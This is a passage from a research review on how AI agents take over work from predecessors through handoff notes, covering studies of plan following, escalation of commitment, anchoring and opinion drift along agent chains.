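Inherited plans can also be wrong because they leave out steps. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent built on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small, all released in 2025 or earlier. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers varied this plan in the agent's instructions.

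| Plan | Effect on tasks solved, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| Standard | (baseline) |
| No plan | fewer for all models, only slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral |
| Without reproducing the bug | notably fewer |
| Without validating the patch | far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| With the existing tests run first and last | fewer for DeepSeek-V3, little change for GPT-5 mini and Devstral |
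| With a summary of changes at the end | little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| With the patch before the reproduction test | somewhat fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral |
| Standard, repeated every five steps | more |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan is worse than none. GPT-5 mini and Devstral have each learned a workflow that resembles the standard plan, and they fall back on it when the instructions contain no plan. When the instructions listed every phase except reproducing the bug, the incomplete plan displaced that workflow, and the models reproduced the bug less consistently than they did with no plan. A payment note that lists "rewrite the remaining five files, then deploy" could likewise keep a successor from testing a diagnosis that it would have tested if the note had said nothing about next steps.

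The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is weaker. Its success rate fell sharply under the incomplete plans, but in hundreds of tasks it failed because it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format. The harmless instruction to summarise changes at the end caused the same failure in 413 tasks, so R1's results seem to reflect its sensitivity to any change in the prompt more than the quality of the plan.

The models sometimes departed from the plans they were given. When the plan put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral often wrote the test first. DeepSeek-V3 tended to skip that test even when the standard plan called for it. Liu and colleagues measured how closely agents followed a plan by taking the geometric mean of three scores: the share of planned phases that occur, the share that occur in the right order, and a score that falls when the agent adds phases of its own. Under a four-phase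 plan, an agent that only finds the code and patches it scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for an overall 0.63.

Following a sensible plan could also do harm. Each model solved between 11 and 34 tasks without a plan that it had failed with the standard one. Most of these differences came down to chance, but between 4 and 16 per model held up when the researchers allowed for variation between runs. In these cases the agent had followed the plan, written a test that misrepresented the bug, and then kept changing its patch to satisfy the faulty test. Without the plan it skipped the test and fixed the code. (It may also have seen the solution in training, since the tasks come from a public benchmark.)

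The reminders improved results. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the plan otherwise loses influence as the context fills with other text. The same reasoning suggests that a bad inherited plan would also lose influence over a long episode, unless something keeps repeating it, such as a progress file that the successor rereads every few steps.

The operator gave the agent all these plans in its instructions, and an agent has more reason to follow an operator than a predecessor. The study therefore shows how much a flawed plan hurts an agent's performance when the agent takes it as an instruction. The harm might be smaller for a successor that treats the plan as advice.

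### Investing in a failing division

A successor may also keep a failing plan because so much has already been invested in it, which psychologists call *escalation of commitment*. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, a business task that researchers first used on people in the 1970s. A company puts $10 million into one of its two divisions. Five years later, the model sees the results and divides another $20 million between the divisions. In some runs the model had chosen which division got the $10 million, and in others a predecessor had. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to that division, averaged over 500 runs per condition.

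| Who made the first investment | After poor results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

In the original experiment, people persisted most when they had made the failing choice themselves. The model moved most of the money away from the failing choice whether it had made that choice or inherited it, and it gave slightly *less* to its own. The difference of $0.53 million is under 3% of the budget, and ownership may not be the cause, because when the model had made the first choice, it was also told in the prompt that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgment.

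The inherited case is encouraging for handoffs, since the model could evidently drop a predecessor's plan when the figures were against it. When an executive proposed putting more money into a failing division, the model, acting as an adviser, supported the proposal in none of 500 runs. But the task made changing course easy, because both divisions were ready to take the money and switching wasted nothing. In the payment case, however, two rewritten files become useless if the successor stops.

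Two further studies in the paper found a lot of escalation. In one, two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. They escalated in 99.2% of runs when they were equals and in 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. However, the figures behind these rates are inconsistent. The paper reports that an average of 99.2% of the money in one group and 46.2% in the other went to consumer products, one of the two divisions, but it gives the average across both groups as 48.7%. The groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 73%. Because of this discrepancy, the result needs repeating before anybody relies on it.

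In the other study, the prompt cast the model as an executive who had championed the failing division for two decades, owned stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce with a child's tuition to pay. The model gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. Barkett and colleagues compare this with an even split, but they did not test a version without the pressures. The stock options also give the character a selfish reason to fund the division, so some of the 69% may be a sensible choice for that character. Handoff notes rarely include such personal pressures, but one that says "we have promised management this rewrite" would also give the successor a reason to persist unrelated to the diagnosis.

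### Fewer alternatives, or more

To drop a plan, a successor needs some idea of the alternatives. In *When Context Hurts*, Vigraham (2026) measured how a previous team's material changes the range of options that agents discuss. Teams of five agents running Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, designed ten pieces of software. For each design, Vigraham had listed five to ten decisions that involve a trade-off, and another copy of Sonnet 4 counted how many the team discussed. The effects were largest for a rate limiter, which caps how many requests a user can send, and a Kubernetes operator, which manages software running on a cluster of machines. The table shows the average share of the listed decisions that teams discussed in these two tasks, over 20 runs per condition.

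| Material from a previous team | Rate limiter | Kubernetes operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 48% |
| Alternatives the team had rejected | 70% | 43% |
| Full transcript of the discussion | 59% | 26% |
| Finished code | 37% | 33% |
| None, but an unrelated document | 39% | 47% |

Without added text, the agents nearly always built the standard rate limiter and hardly discussed anything else. Almost any added text, even an irrelevant document, made them consider alternatives. For the Kubernetes operator, they already considered a wide range of designs without added text, and the previous team's transcript or code narrowed the discussion. Vigraham interprets both results as anchoring, in which an inherited design competes with the model's habitual solution if it has one and otherwise becomes the solution the model settles on.

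Vigraham claims that the share discussed without any added material predicts whether such material will help. Across the ten tasks, that share had a correlation of −0.82 with the largest gain from any document. This result depends almost entirely on the rate limiter task, without which the correlation in the published figures is only about −0.2. All the added material helped on the rate limiter, but transcripts or code reduced the discussion on several other tasks. Of the 60 comparisons, 7 showed a significant gain, 6 of them on the rate limiter, and 11 showed a significant loss.

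A shorter discussion isn't necessarily worse. If the previous team had already weighed two storage methods and explained its choice, the next team can reasonably use the result without repeating the debate. Vigraham counted the trade-offs that a team discussed but did not measure the quality of its design. Inheriting code is more worrying than inheriting a transcript, because code shows what the previous team chose without the reasons, and it significantly reduced discussion on four tasks.

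The list of rejected alternatives produced the largest gain and no significant loss on any task, so including one may be an easy way to improve a handoff note. For the payment test, the list could include an expired certificate, with a note that the predecessor considered it and set it aside without checking. But the list may not help if the successor's instructions already prescribe a solution. When Vigraham told teams to extend a given piece of code for a task scheduler, the share of trade-offs they discussed fell from 28% to 11%, and no material from a previous team raised it again.

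### Which designs measure lock-in

To measure lock-in, an experiment would have to compare a slanted note with a neutral record and then give the agent evidence against the plan. No experiment in this section does both.

| Study | Neutral record of the same facts | New evidence against the plan | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and colleagues | no | no, the correct goal was in the instructions at the takeover | imitation of recorded behaviour |
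| *Handoff Debt* | no, the comparison group had no history | not controlled | performance and effort |
| Ganz and colleagues | no, the comparison group had no history | not controlled | performance and cost |
| Liu and colleagues | no | not controlled | compliance and performance |
| Barkett and colleagues | no | yes, five years of poor results | persistence after failure |
| Vigraham | no | no | breadth of discussion |

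The investment task comes closest to isolating the effect of an inherited commitment. It lacks only a comparison group that sees the same figures without learning which division received the first $10 million. The effect would be the difference between what that group gave the failing division and the roughly $5.2 million it received from agents who knew about the earlier investment. For example, the effect would be about $2.2 million if the comparison group gave $3 million, and zero if it also gave $5.2 million.

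Testing for lock-in in the trading simulation would require an earlier handoff. Menon and colleagues had the successor take over ten steps after the goal had switched, when the inherited behaviour was already wrong. If it took over a few steps before the switch, it would inherit a plan that was still right and then see the emissions figure fall below the threshold. Half of the successors could read the predecessor's full reasoning and the other half a plain list of its trades, with the same portfolio and messages. Lock-in would be the difference between the two groups in how many successors still held low-emission stocks ten steps after the switch. Ten runs per model would probably be too few to detect it, since even 20 in each group were too few in the payment example.

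## How far influence travels through successive agents

The successor that reads the payment note will write its own note when its episode ends. A three-day rewrite could pass through a dozen agents this way, each reading only the previous agent's note. Whether the effect of "Confirmed" fades along the way depends mostly on what else those agents can read.

### A weighted average along the chain

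Let an agent's stance be the probability it gives to a race condition. A simple model makes that stance a weighted average of the one the agent receives and the one its own evidence implies:

$$x_h = a\,x_{h-1} + (1-a)\,e_h.$$

Here $x_{h-1}$ is the stance in the note, $e_h$ is what the agent would conclude from its evidence alone, and $a$ is the *inherited weight*, between 0 and 1. (It isn't simply one minus the prior weight, which acts on log-odds.) If the evidence implies the same stance $e$ for every agent, the slant shrinks by the same factor at each handoff:

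$$x_h - e = a^h\,(x_0 - e).$$

Suppose the payment note conveys a probability of 0.90 and the logs alone imply 0.30. The table follows three handoffs, with invented numbers throughout.

| What each successor has besides the note | In the note | After 1 handoff | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The logs, inherited weight 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Nothing, and it copies the stance | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
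| Nothing, but half its stance comes from a habit of assuming even odds | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Successors with the logs move towards 0.30, while those that copy preserve the slant completely. In the last row, the stance fades without any evidence. It would fade the same way if the race condition were real, so a fading stance alone doesn't show that a chain is correcting an error.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar result for a vote that is somewhat better than chance. If each handoff preserves a fraction $\gamma$ of the vote's advantage over chance, $\gamma^L$ of it remains after $L$ handoffs, and a chain that only relays the vote can't add information. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 35% of the advantage is left after ten handoffs.

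A slant can do damage before it fades. Suppose each successor continues the rewrite only if it thinks a race condition is more likely than not. With an inherited weight of 0.5, the second successor stops the rewrite. With a weight of 0.8, the successors' stances are 0.78, 0.68, 0.61, 0.55 and 0.497, so the first four continue rewriting the queue and the fifth stops.

A low inherited weight also discards good information, so lower isn't always better. Suppose the predecessor and three successors each find independent evidence of equal quality. The last successor should give each finding a weight of one quarter. If $a$ is fixed at 0.5, it instead gives its own finding a weight of one half and the predecessor's one eighth. The ideal inherited weight in this case rises along the chain, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4, because the inherited stance combines more evidence at each step.

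### Opinion models and hidden anchors

Models of this kind come from research on how opinions spread through groups of people. In the DeGroot model of 1974, each person repeatedly adopts a weighted average of the opinions around them, and under mild conditions the group reaches a consensus. The Friedkin-Johnsen model of 1990 adds stubbornness. As *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of the field, describes it, each person has a fixed private opinion and an expressed opinion that changes, and a *susceptibility* determines how much other people's opinions count:

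$$x_i(k+1) = \lambda \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(k) + (1-\lambda)\,x_i(0).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the share of person $i$'s attention that goes to person $j$, and $\lambda$ is the susceptibility. A handoff chain is the special case in which each agent hears from one predecessor and updates once, and its private opinion is its own reading of the evidence. The susceptibility is then the inherited weight. Unlike people in a group, a successor can't change its predecessor's opinion.

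Experiments with groups of language models suggest that the models hold assigned opinions only weakly. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that conversations between agents mostly followed the Friedkin-Johnsen model, with susceptibilities from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large, though Mistral Large fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model worst. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) had groups of 30 agents running on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control. The weight on an agent's initial opinion never exceeded 0.04.

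The agents in that study were instead pulled towards an opinion that depended on the model and the topic, with a weight of 0.17 to 0.37. Allowing for this pull cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The estimate may partly reflect how Probine and colleagues measured opinions, and a position assigned in a prompt gives an agent less reason to resist the pull than a log file would. But a shared pull would matter in handoffs, because successive agents running the same model could drift to the diagnosis that model tends to give, whatever the note or the logs contained.

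In both classical models, no agent's opinion can become more extreme than the most extreme starting opinion. If the opinion based on the note is 0.90 and the one based on the logs is 0.30, every later opinion lies between them. These models therefore can't describe how a guess becomes a certainty as agents pass it on.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) found that a group of agents can move beyond the range of its members' starting answers. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, then revised their answers over five rounds, each seeing its own previous answer and one neighbour's. In one case, Llama-3.1-70B agents raised the probability of COVID from 0.60 to 0.93, although none had started that high. In 30 runs per model, the probability of the correct disease rose more than 10 points above every agent's starting value 77% of the time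 for Llama, 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b.

To explain this, they add a pull towards a belief that the agent never states outright:

$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + \alpha\,\big(x_j(k) - x_i(k)\big) + \beta_i\,\big(b_i - x_i(k)\big).$$

Here $x_j$ is the neighbour's opinion and $b_i$ is the *hidden anchor*, which is a supposed belief of the model, not a number in its context. If $b_i$ equals the agent's first answer, the rule reduces to the tested version of Friedkin-Johnsen. The estimated strength of the pull was about the same in all three models, 0.34 to 0.36, but only Llama's anchors lay far from its first answers.

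A rule with more free parameters always fits known data better, so Pokharel and Dantu also tested theirs on runs left out of the fit. For Llama, it explained 44% of the variation in how opinions changed, compared with about 5% for the classical models. For Qwen, it did no better than the classical models, and for gpt-oss its predictions were worse than guessing the average change. The evidence for hidden anchors therefore comes from one model from 2024 and ten diagnoses. Llama also reached the right diagnosis in only 43% of runs, against 57% for the other two models, so whatever pulled its agents did not reliably pull them toward the right diagnosis.

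A stance can also become more extreme through small distortions as agents pass it on. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the GPT models exaggerated stances in both directions, while Claude mainly exaggerated negative ones. These errors accumulated into a confident but wrong consensus in groups whose members only averaged each other's views. Groups whose members were also pulled back toward their initial stance absorbed most of the error.

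The chain model gives the same result. If every handoff adds a distortion $c$ to the message, the stance settles at $e + ac/(1-a)$, where $e$ is the evidence and $a$ is the inherited weight. With $c = 0.05$, the stance settles 0.05 above the evidence when $a = 0.5$ and 0.45 above it when $a = 0.9$. When $a = 1$, the stance rises by 0.05 at each handoff until it reaches the end of the scale.

### Ten comments and three agents

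In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) measured how far a slant travels along a chain of three agents. Their cases were the 31 legislators and one mayor who faced recall votes in Taiwan in 2025. Each agent in turn judged whether the official should be removed, on a scale from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly for it). The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in nine combinations. All three models date from 2025, and their training data ends before the votes.

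Every agent received the same official evidence, which consisted of Wikipedia background and 7,108 posts from the officials' Facebook pages. The first agent also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of them in favour of recall. It passed on its stance, confidence and reasons, but the later agents never saw the comments.

Hsu and colleagues compared each chain with a matching chain in which nobody saw the comments. The difference between the two chains is the shift that the comments caused.

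| Agent | Shift towards recall | Share of the previous agent's shift | Share of the first agent's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.171 | | 100% |
| Second | 0.105 | 61% | 61% |
| Third | 0.078 | 74% | 46% |

Ten comments moved the first agents from an average stance of −0.18 to almost neutral. The effect ranged from 0.28 for Claude to 0.07 for Gemini, and Gemini's was too small to be statistically significant on its own. More extreme comments had about twice the effect of milder ones, but showing fifty comments instead of ten reduced the effect.

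If the inherited weight were constant, the share kept would be the same at both handoffs. It rose from 61% to 74%, but the estimates are too uncertain to conclude much from the increase. A mirrored set of comments against recall caused a smaller first shift of −0.066, which faded to −0.058 and then −0.047, so the third agent kept 71% of the first shift. That first shift wasn't clearly different from zero, so it is weak evidence on whether slants in one direction last longer.

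A chain of three agents is too short to show whether the influence eventually vanishes. If each handoff kept 67.5% of the shift, the third agent's shift would be 0.078, as measured, and the sixth agent's would be 0.024, with later shifts approaching zero. But the three measured values also fit a curve that levels off at 0.059, about a third of the original shift, and on that curve the sixth agent's shift would be 0.061. The two curves differ by only 0.010 at the second agent and not at all at the third. Hsu and colleagues claim only that agents return *towards* the stance their evidence implies, and name longer chains as the direct test.

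When all three agents could read the comments, the shift in the later agents was 0.032 larger. In the chain model, this changes $e_h$, because each later agent's own evidence now includes the slanted comments. The influence therefore faded in the other chains partly because later agents could not read the comments.

### What the message carried

Hsu and colleagues also varied what each agent passed on. They had no matching chains without comments for these runs, so they measured drift from the stance each model took when given only the official evidence.

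| Message from the previous agent | Average drift in the later agents |
|---|---|
| Stance, confidence and reasons | 0.097 |
| Reasons only | 0.067 |
| Stance and confidence only | 0.021 |

Removing the reasons left 22% of the drift, while keeping only the reasons left 69%. This shows that a bare number had little influence on agents that could read the evidence. The arguments themselves may not have persuaded the agents, though, because a paragraph of reasons can also state a conclusion in words.

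The payment note is closer to the bare number because it gives no reasons for "Confirmed race condition", so a successor with all the logs might discount it. Adding a plausible explanation would make a predecessor's diagnosis more likely to be accepted through several handoffs. Asking agents to justify their conclusions could therefore make honest notes easier to check but slanted ones more persuasive.

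Only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons restated a specific claim from the injected comments, so checking the reasons for those claims would have caught very little. The agents whose reasons restated none had still moved by 0.147. Their reasons were more negative in tone than those of agents that hadn't seen the comments, and Hsu and colleagues conclude that the comments influenced the agents through tone rather than argument.

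The comments may also have led agents to use the official evidence selectively. The model that looked for restated claims was told not to count points that the official material already supported, so it would have found no restated claims from an agent that responded to the comments by choosing the official facts that favoured recall. Similarly, a successor in a coding task might never repeat "race condition" but report only the log entries about the queue.

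### How receivers corrected the stance

In 366 of the 576 handoffs, an agent received a stance that differed from the one the same model had formed from the official evidence alone. The receiver changed the inherited stance in 42% of these cases and adopted exactly its evidence-only stance in 22%. On average, it moved 24% of the way from the inherited stance to the evidence-only one.

It therefore copied the inherited stance exactly in the other 58%. The average shift declines smoothly, but it combines agents that correct a lot with agents that don't correct at all. If the two handoffs in a chain were independent, about a third of inherited disagreements would pass through both unchanged. The weighted average therefore describes many chains together better than it describes any one agent.

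Receivers corrected more when the disagreement was larger. The average correction was 0.128 when the two stances were one step apart on the seven-point scale and 0.222 when they were at least three steps apart. If both averages are on the −1 to +1 scale, where one step is 0.33, receivers corrected about 38% of a one-step gap and at most 22% of a gap of three steps or more. The correction would then grow more slowly than the distance, although Hsu and colleagues call it a discount in proportion to the distance. An extreme inherited stance would lose more in absolute terms but keep a larger share of its influence.

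Receivers on the same model as the sender copied the stance in 76% of these handoffs, compared with 53% for receivers on a different model. The shift in later agents was also larger in chains that used one model throughout (0.116 against 0.079), although this difference could easily be due to chance. Since a successor often runs on the same model as its predecessor, the average results may somewhat understate the influence in ordinary handoffs.

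The prompt also helped the receivers, because it described the inherited judgment as "for reference only" and instructed them to form their own from the evidence. Notes pasted into an agent's instructions usually lack that advice.

Hsu and colleagues also didn't rule out that each receiving model was drifting back to its usual stance on recalls in general, as the agents in the group discussions did, rather than to the view the evidence supported. Running the chains on cases where the evidence points against that stance would separate the two explanations.

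Returning to the evidence also does not make a judgment right. If the evidence is one-sided, a chain of agents would move away from a predecessor's fair judgment just as readily as from a biased one. Whether an official should be recalled has no correct answer, and much of the official evidence came from the officials' own pages. Those posts may be why the models leaned against recall before they saw any comments.

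### Relays without the original evidence

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 agents running on Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next one.

In one study, ten short texts described the link between artificial sweeteners and weight with different degrees of certainty, from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale. After 100 handoffs, all of them scored close to 4.4. Texts that started out cautious ended at 4.29 on average and assertive ones at 4.54, so the original wording still had a very small effect. The last row of the payment table shows the same pattern, with stances drifting towards a habitual position. The chain made assertive wording more cautious and cautious wording more assertive, with no means of checking which was justified.

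The certainty with which a claim is worded can change while the claim itself stays the same. A note that begins as "confirmed race condition" might become "the likely cause is a race condition" and stay that way for ninety handoffs, because no agent reads anything that points to the evidence that confirmed it.

In another study, Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details from a 195-word news article as agents passed it on. About nine survived, and most of the losses came within the first 20 handoffs. The name of the city always survived and quantities mostly did, but hedges had a half-life of one handoff. When four arguments about a policy appeared together, the two that people find more persuasive kept 25% of their content and the other two kept 14%. Arguments that fared worse alongside others often kept much more of their content when they appeared alone. A payment note that listed a leading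 diagnosis and a weaker alternative could lose the alternative in this way, even if no agent had ruled it out.

Requirements can also lose their force in a handoff that still mentions them, as Sun and colleagues found.

A sentence's position can also affect whether it survives repeated summarizing. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a summary that GPT-6 Luna rewrote after every session with a user. A line about the user's favourite skincare brand moved from 40% of the way through the text in session 8 to 93% in session 30. The summary then outgrew its word limit, the software cut text from the end, and the line was gone by session 35. Agents tend to put caveats last, so one such as "nobody has run the test with a single worker" would be cut early.

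### Compressing once and compressing repeatedly

Most agents that inherit work can draw on both the message they receive and what they learn by acting. Liu's relay study covers this case, as each agent inherits a 300-character note and lives one life in a world with hidden rules.

In one of the 56 worlds, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials, one button starts a timed operation and the other completes it. An agent scores between 0 and 5 depending on how far it gets. The starting situation changes with every life, so learning a rule helps the next agent a lot, but memorising a sequence of moves doesn't.

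Liu compared four ways of playing eight lives:

- One agent plays all eight and remembers everything.
- Eight agents play one life each, and each reads the complete record of all earlier lives.
- Eight agents play one life each and read a 300-character note, whose writer could consult the complete record.
- Eight agents play one life each and read a 300-character note, whose writer had seen only the previous note and its own life.

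Each arrangement differs from the one above it in one respect, so the drop in score from each to the next shows the effect of changing the agent, compressing the record once, or compressing it again. The table gives these drops in points over the last four lives, on the ten worlds where each model lost most.

| Model | Changing the agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
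| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Changing the agent did not clearly worsen results. Repeated compression accounted for 82% of Astra's loss and 70% of Sol's, but only 40% of Terra's, which lost as much when it summarised the full record once. These worlds exaggerate the problem. Over all 56 worlds, Sol lost 0.64 points in total, and giving the writer access to the record recovered 0.39 of that. Even so, all six models in the main comparison did worse in the ordinary relay than a single agent did. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life.

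The main problem was that some rules take several lives to work out. An agent sees a lamp blink before its life ends and can't yet tell whether that matters, so it leaves the blink out or records a guess. The next agent sees another lamp blink but has nothing to compare it with. An agent with the full record can compare the two observations and find the rule. The length limit was a smaller problem, since the designers of the worlds could state all the rules in 300 characters.

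This explains why better instructions for the note hardly helped. Asking Sol to revise the old note instead of writing a new one raised its score only from 1.65 to 1.98, and asking for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open lowered it slightly. Lengthening the notes to 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because they had room for uninterpreted observations. Giving the writer the full record raised it to 3.47 with notes still at the original 300 characters.

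Liu measured knowledge rather than slant and planted no errors, but the chains still produced some. When a note stated a fact wrongly, the next note repeated the error in 60% of cases for Sol and 49% for Astra. Otherwise, it more often left the claim out (24% and 31%) than corrected it (16% and 20%). Wrong claims made up only 6% and 4% of the facts in late notes, so in these worlds missing knowledge did more harm than false knowledge.

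The record in these experiments contained only screens and actions, not any agent's reasoning. This makes it close to a neutral record of the facts, which may be why access to it did no harm. In the coding experiments of Ganz and colleagues, by contrast, stronger models did worse with the full record of a weaker predecessor than with no record. A raw log of test results should be safer to hand over than a transcript in which an agent repeatedly argues that the bug is a race condition.

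### When a chain corrects a slant

Both the recall agents and the players in the hidden worlds had evidence of their own. The recall agents could redo the whole judgment from theirs at every step, so they could weigh it against an inherited stance. Players in the hidden worlds often couldn't work out a rule from one life, and they learned about other lives only through the note. A chain of agents corrects a slant when each successor can reach the conclusion again from evidence that the slant hasn't shaped. It tends to preserve the slant when successors can't get that evidence, when they need more than one episode to interpret it, or when every agent reads the same misleading source.

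Coding agents are somewhere between these cases, because the repository is always there but the note affects which parts of it they examine. Suppose a fraction $g$ of a successor's own evidence comes from places the note pointed to and therefore merely reflects the inherited stance. The successor's evidence then implies $(1-g)\,e + g\,x_{h-1}$, and its effective inherited weight becomes

$$a' = a + (1-a)\,g.$$

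With $a = 0.5$ and $g = 0.6$, the effective weight is 0.8. A successor that believes it is giving the note and its own findings equal weight would behave like the slow chain above, in which four agents continue the rewrite before the fifth stops. Its findings would seem independent to it, because it opened the log and read the entry itself.

Earlier agents' work can also constrain a successor that no longer shares their view. By the time it doubts the diagnosis, its predecessors may have rewritten five of the seven files, and finishing the last two may be sensible even if the certificate was the real cause. The inherited stocks in the trading simulation caused a similar problem.

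Liu recommends saving the complete log separately so that whoever writes the next summary can consult it. Storage is cheap, but the writer still has to read a record that grows with every episode. Hsu and colleagues suggest marking which parts of a handoff have a source. For the payment test, the note could give the locations of the one log that shows the collision and of all 20 test runs, with an instruction to write the next note from those files instead of this one. Successors would then no longer copy the word "Confirmed" by default, but they would still have only one log about the queue until one of them ran a new test.
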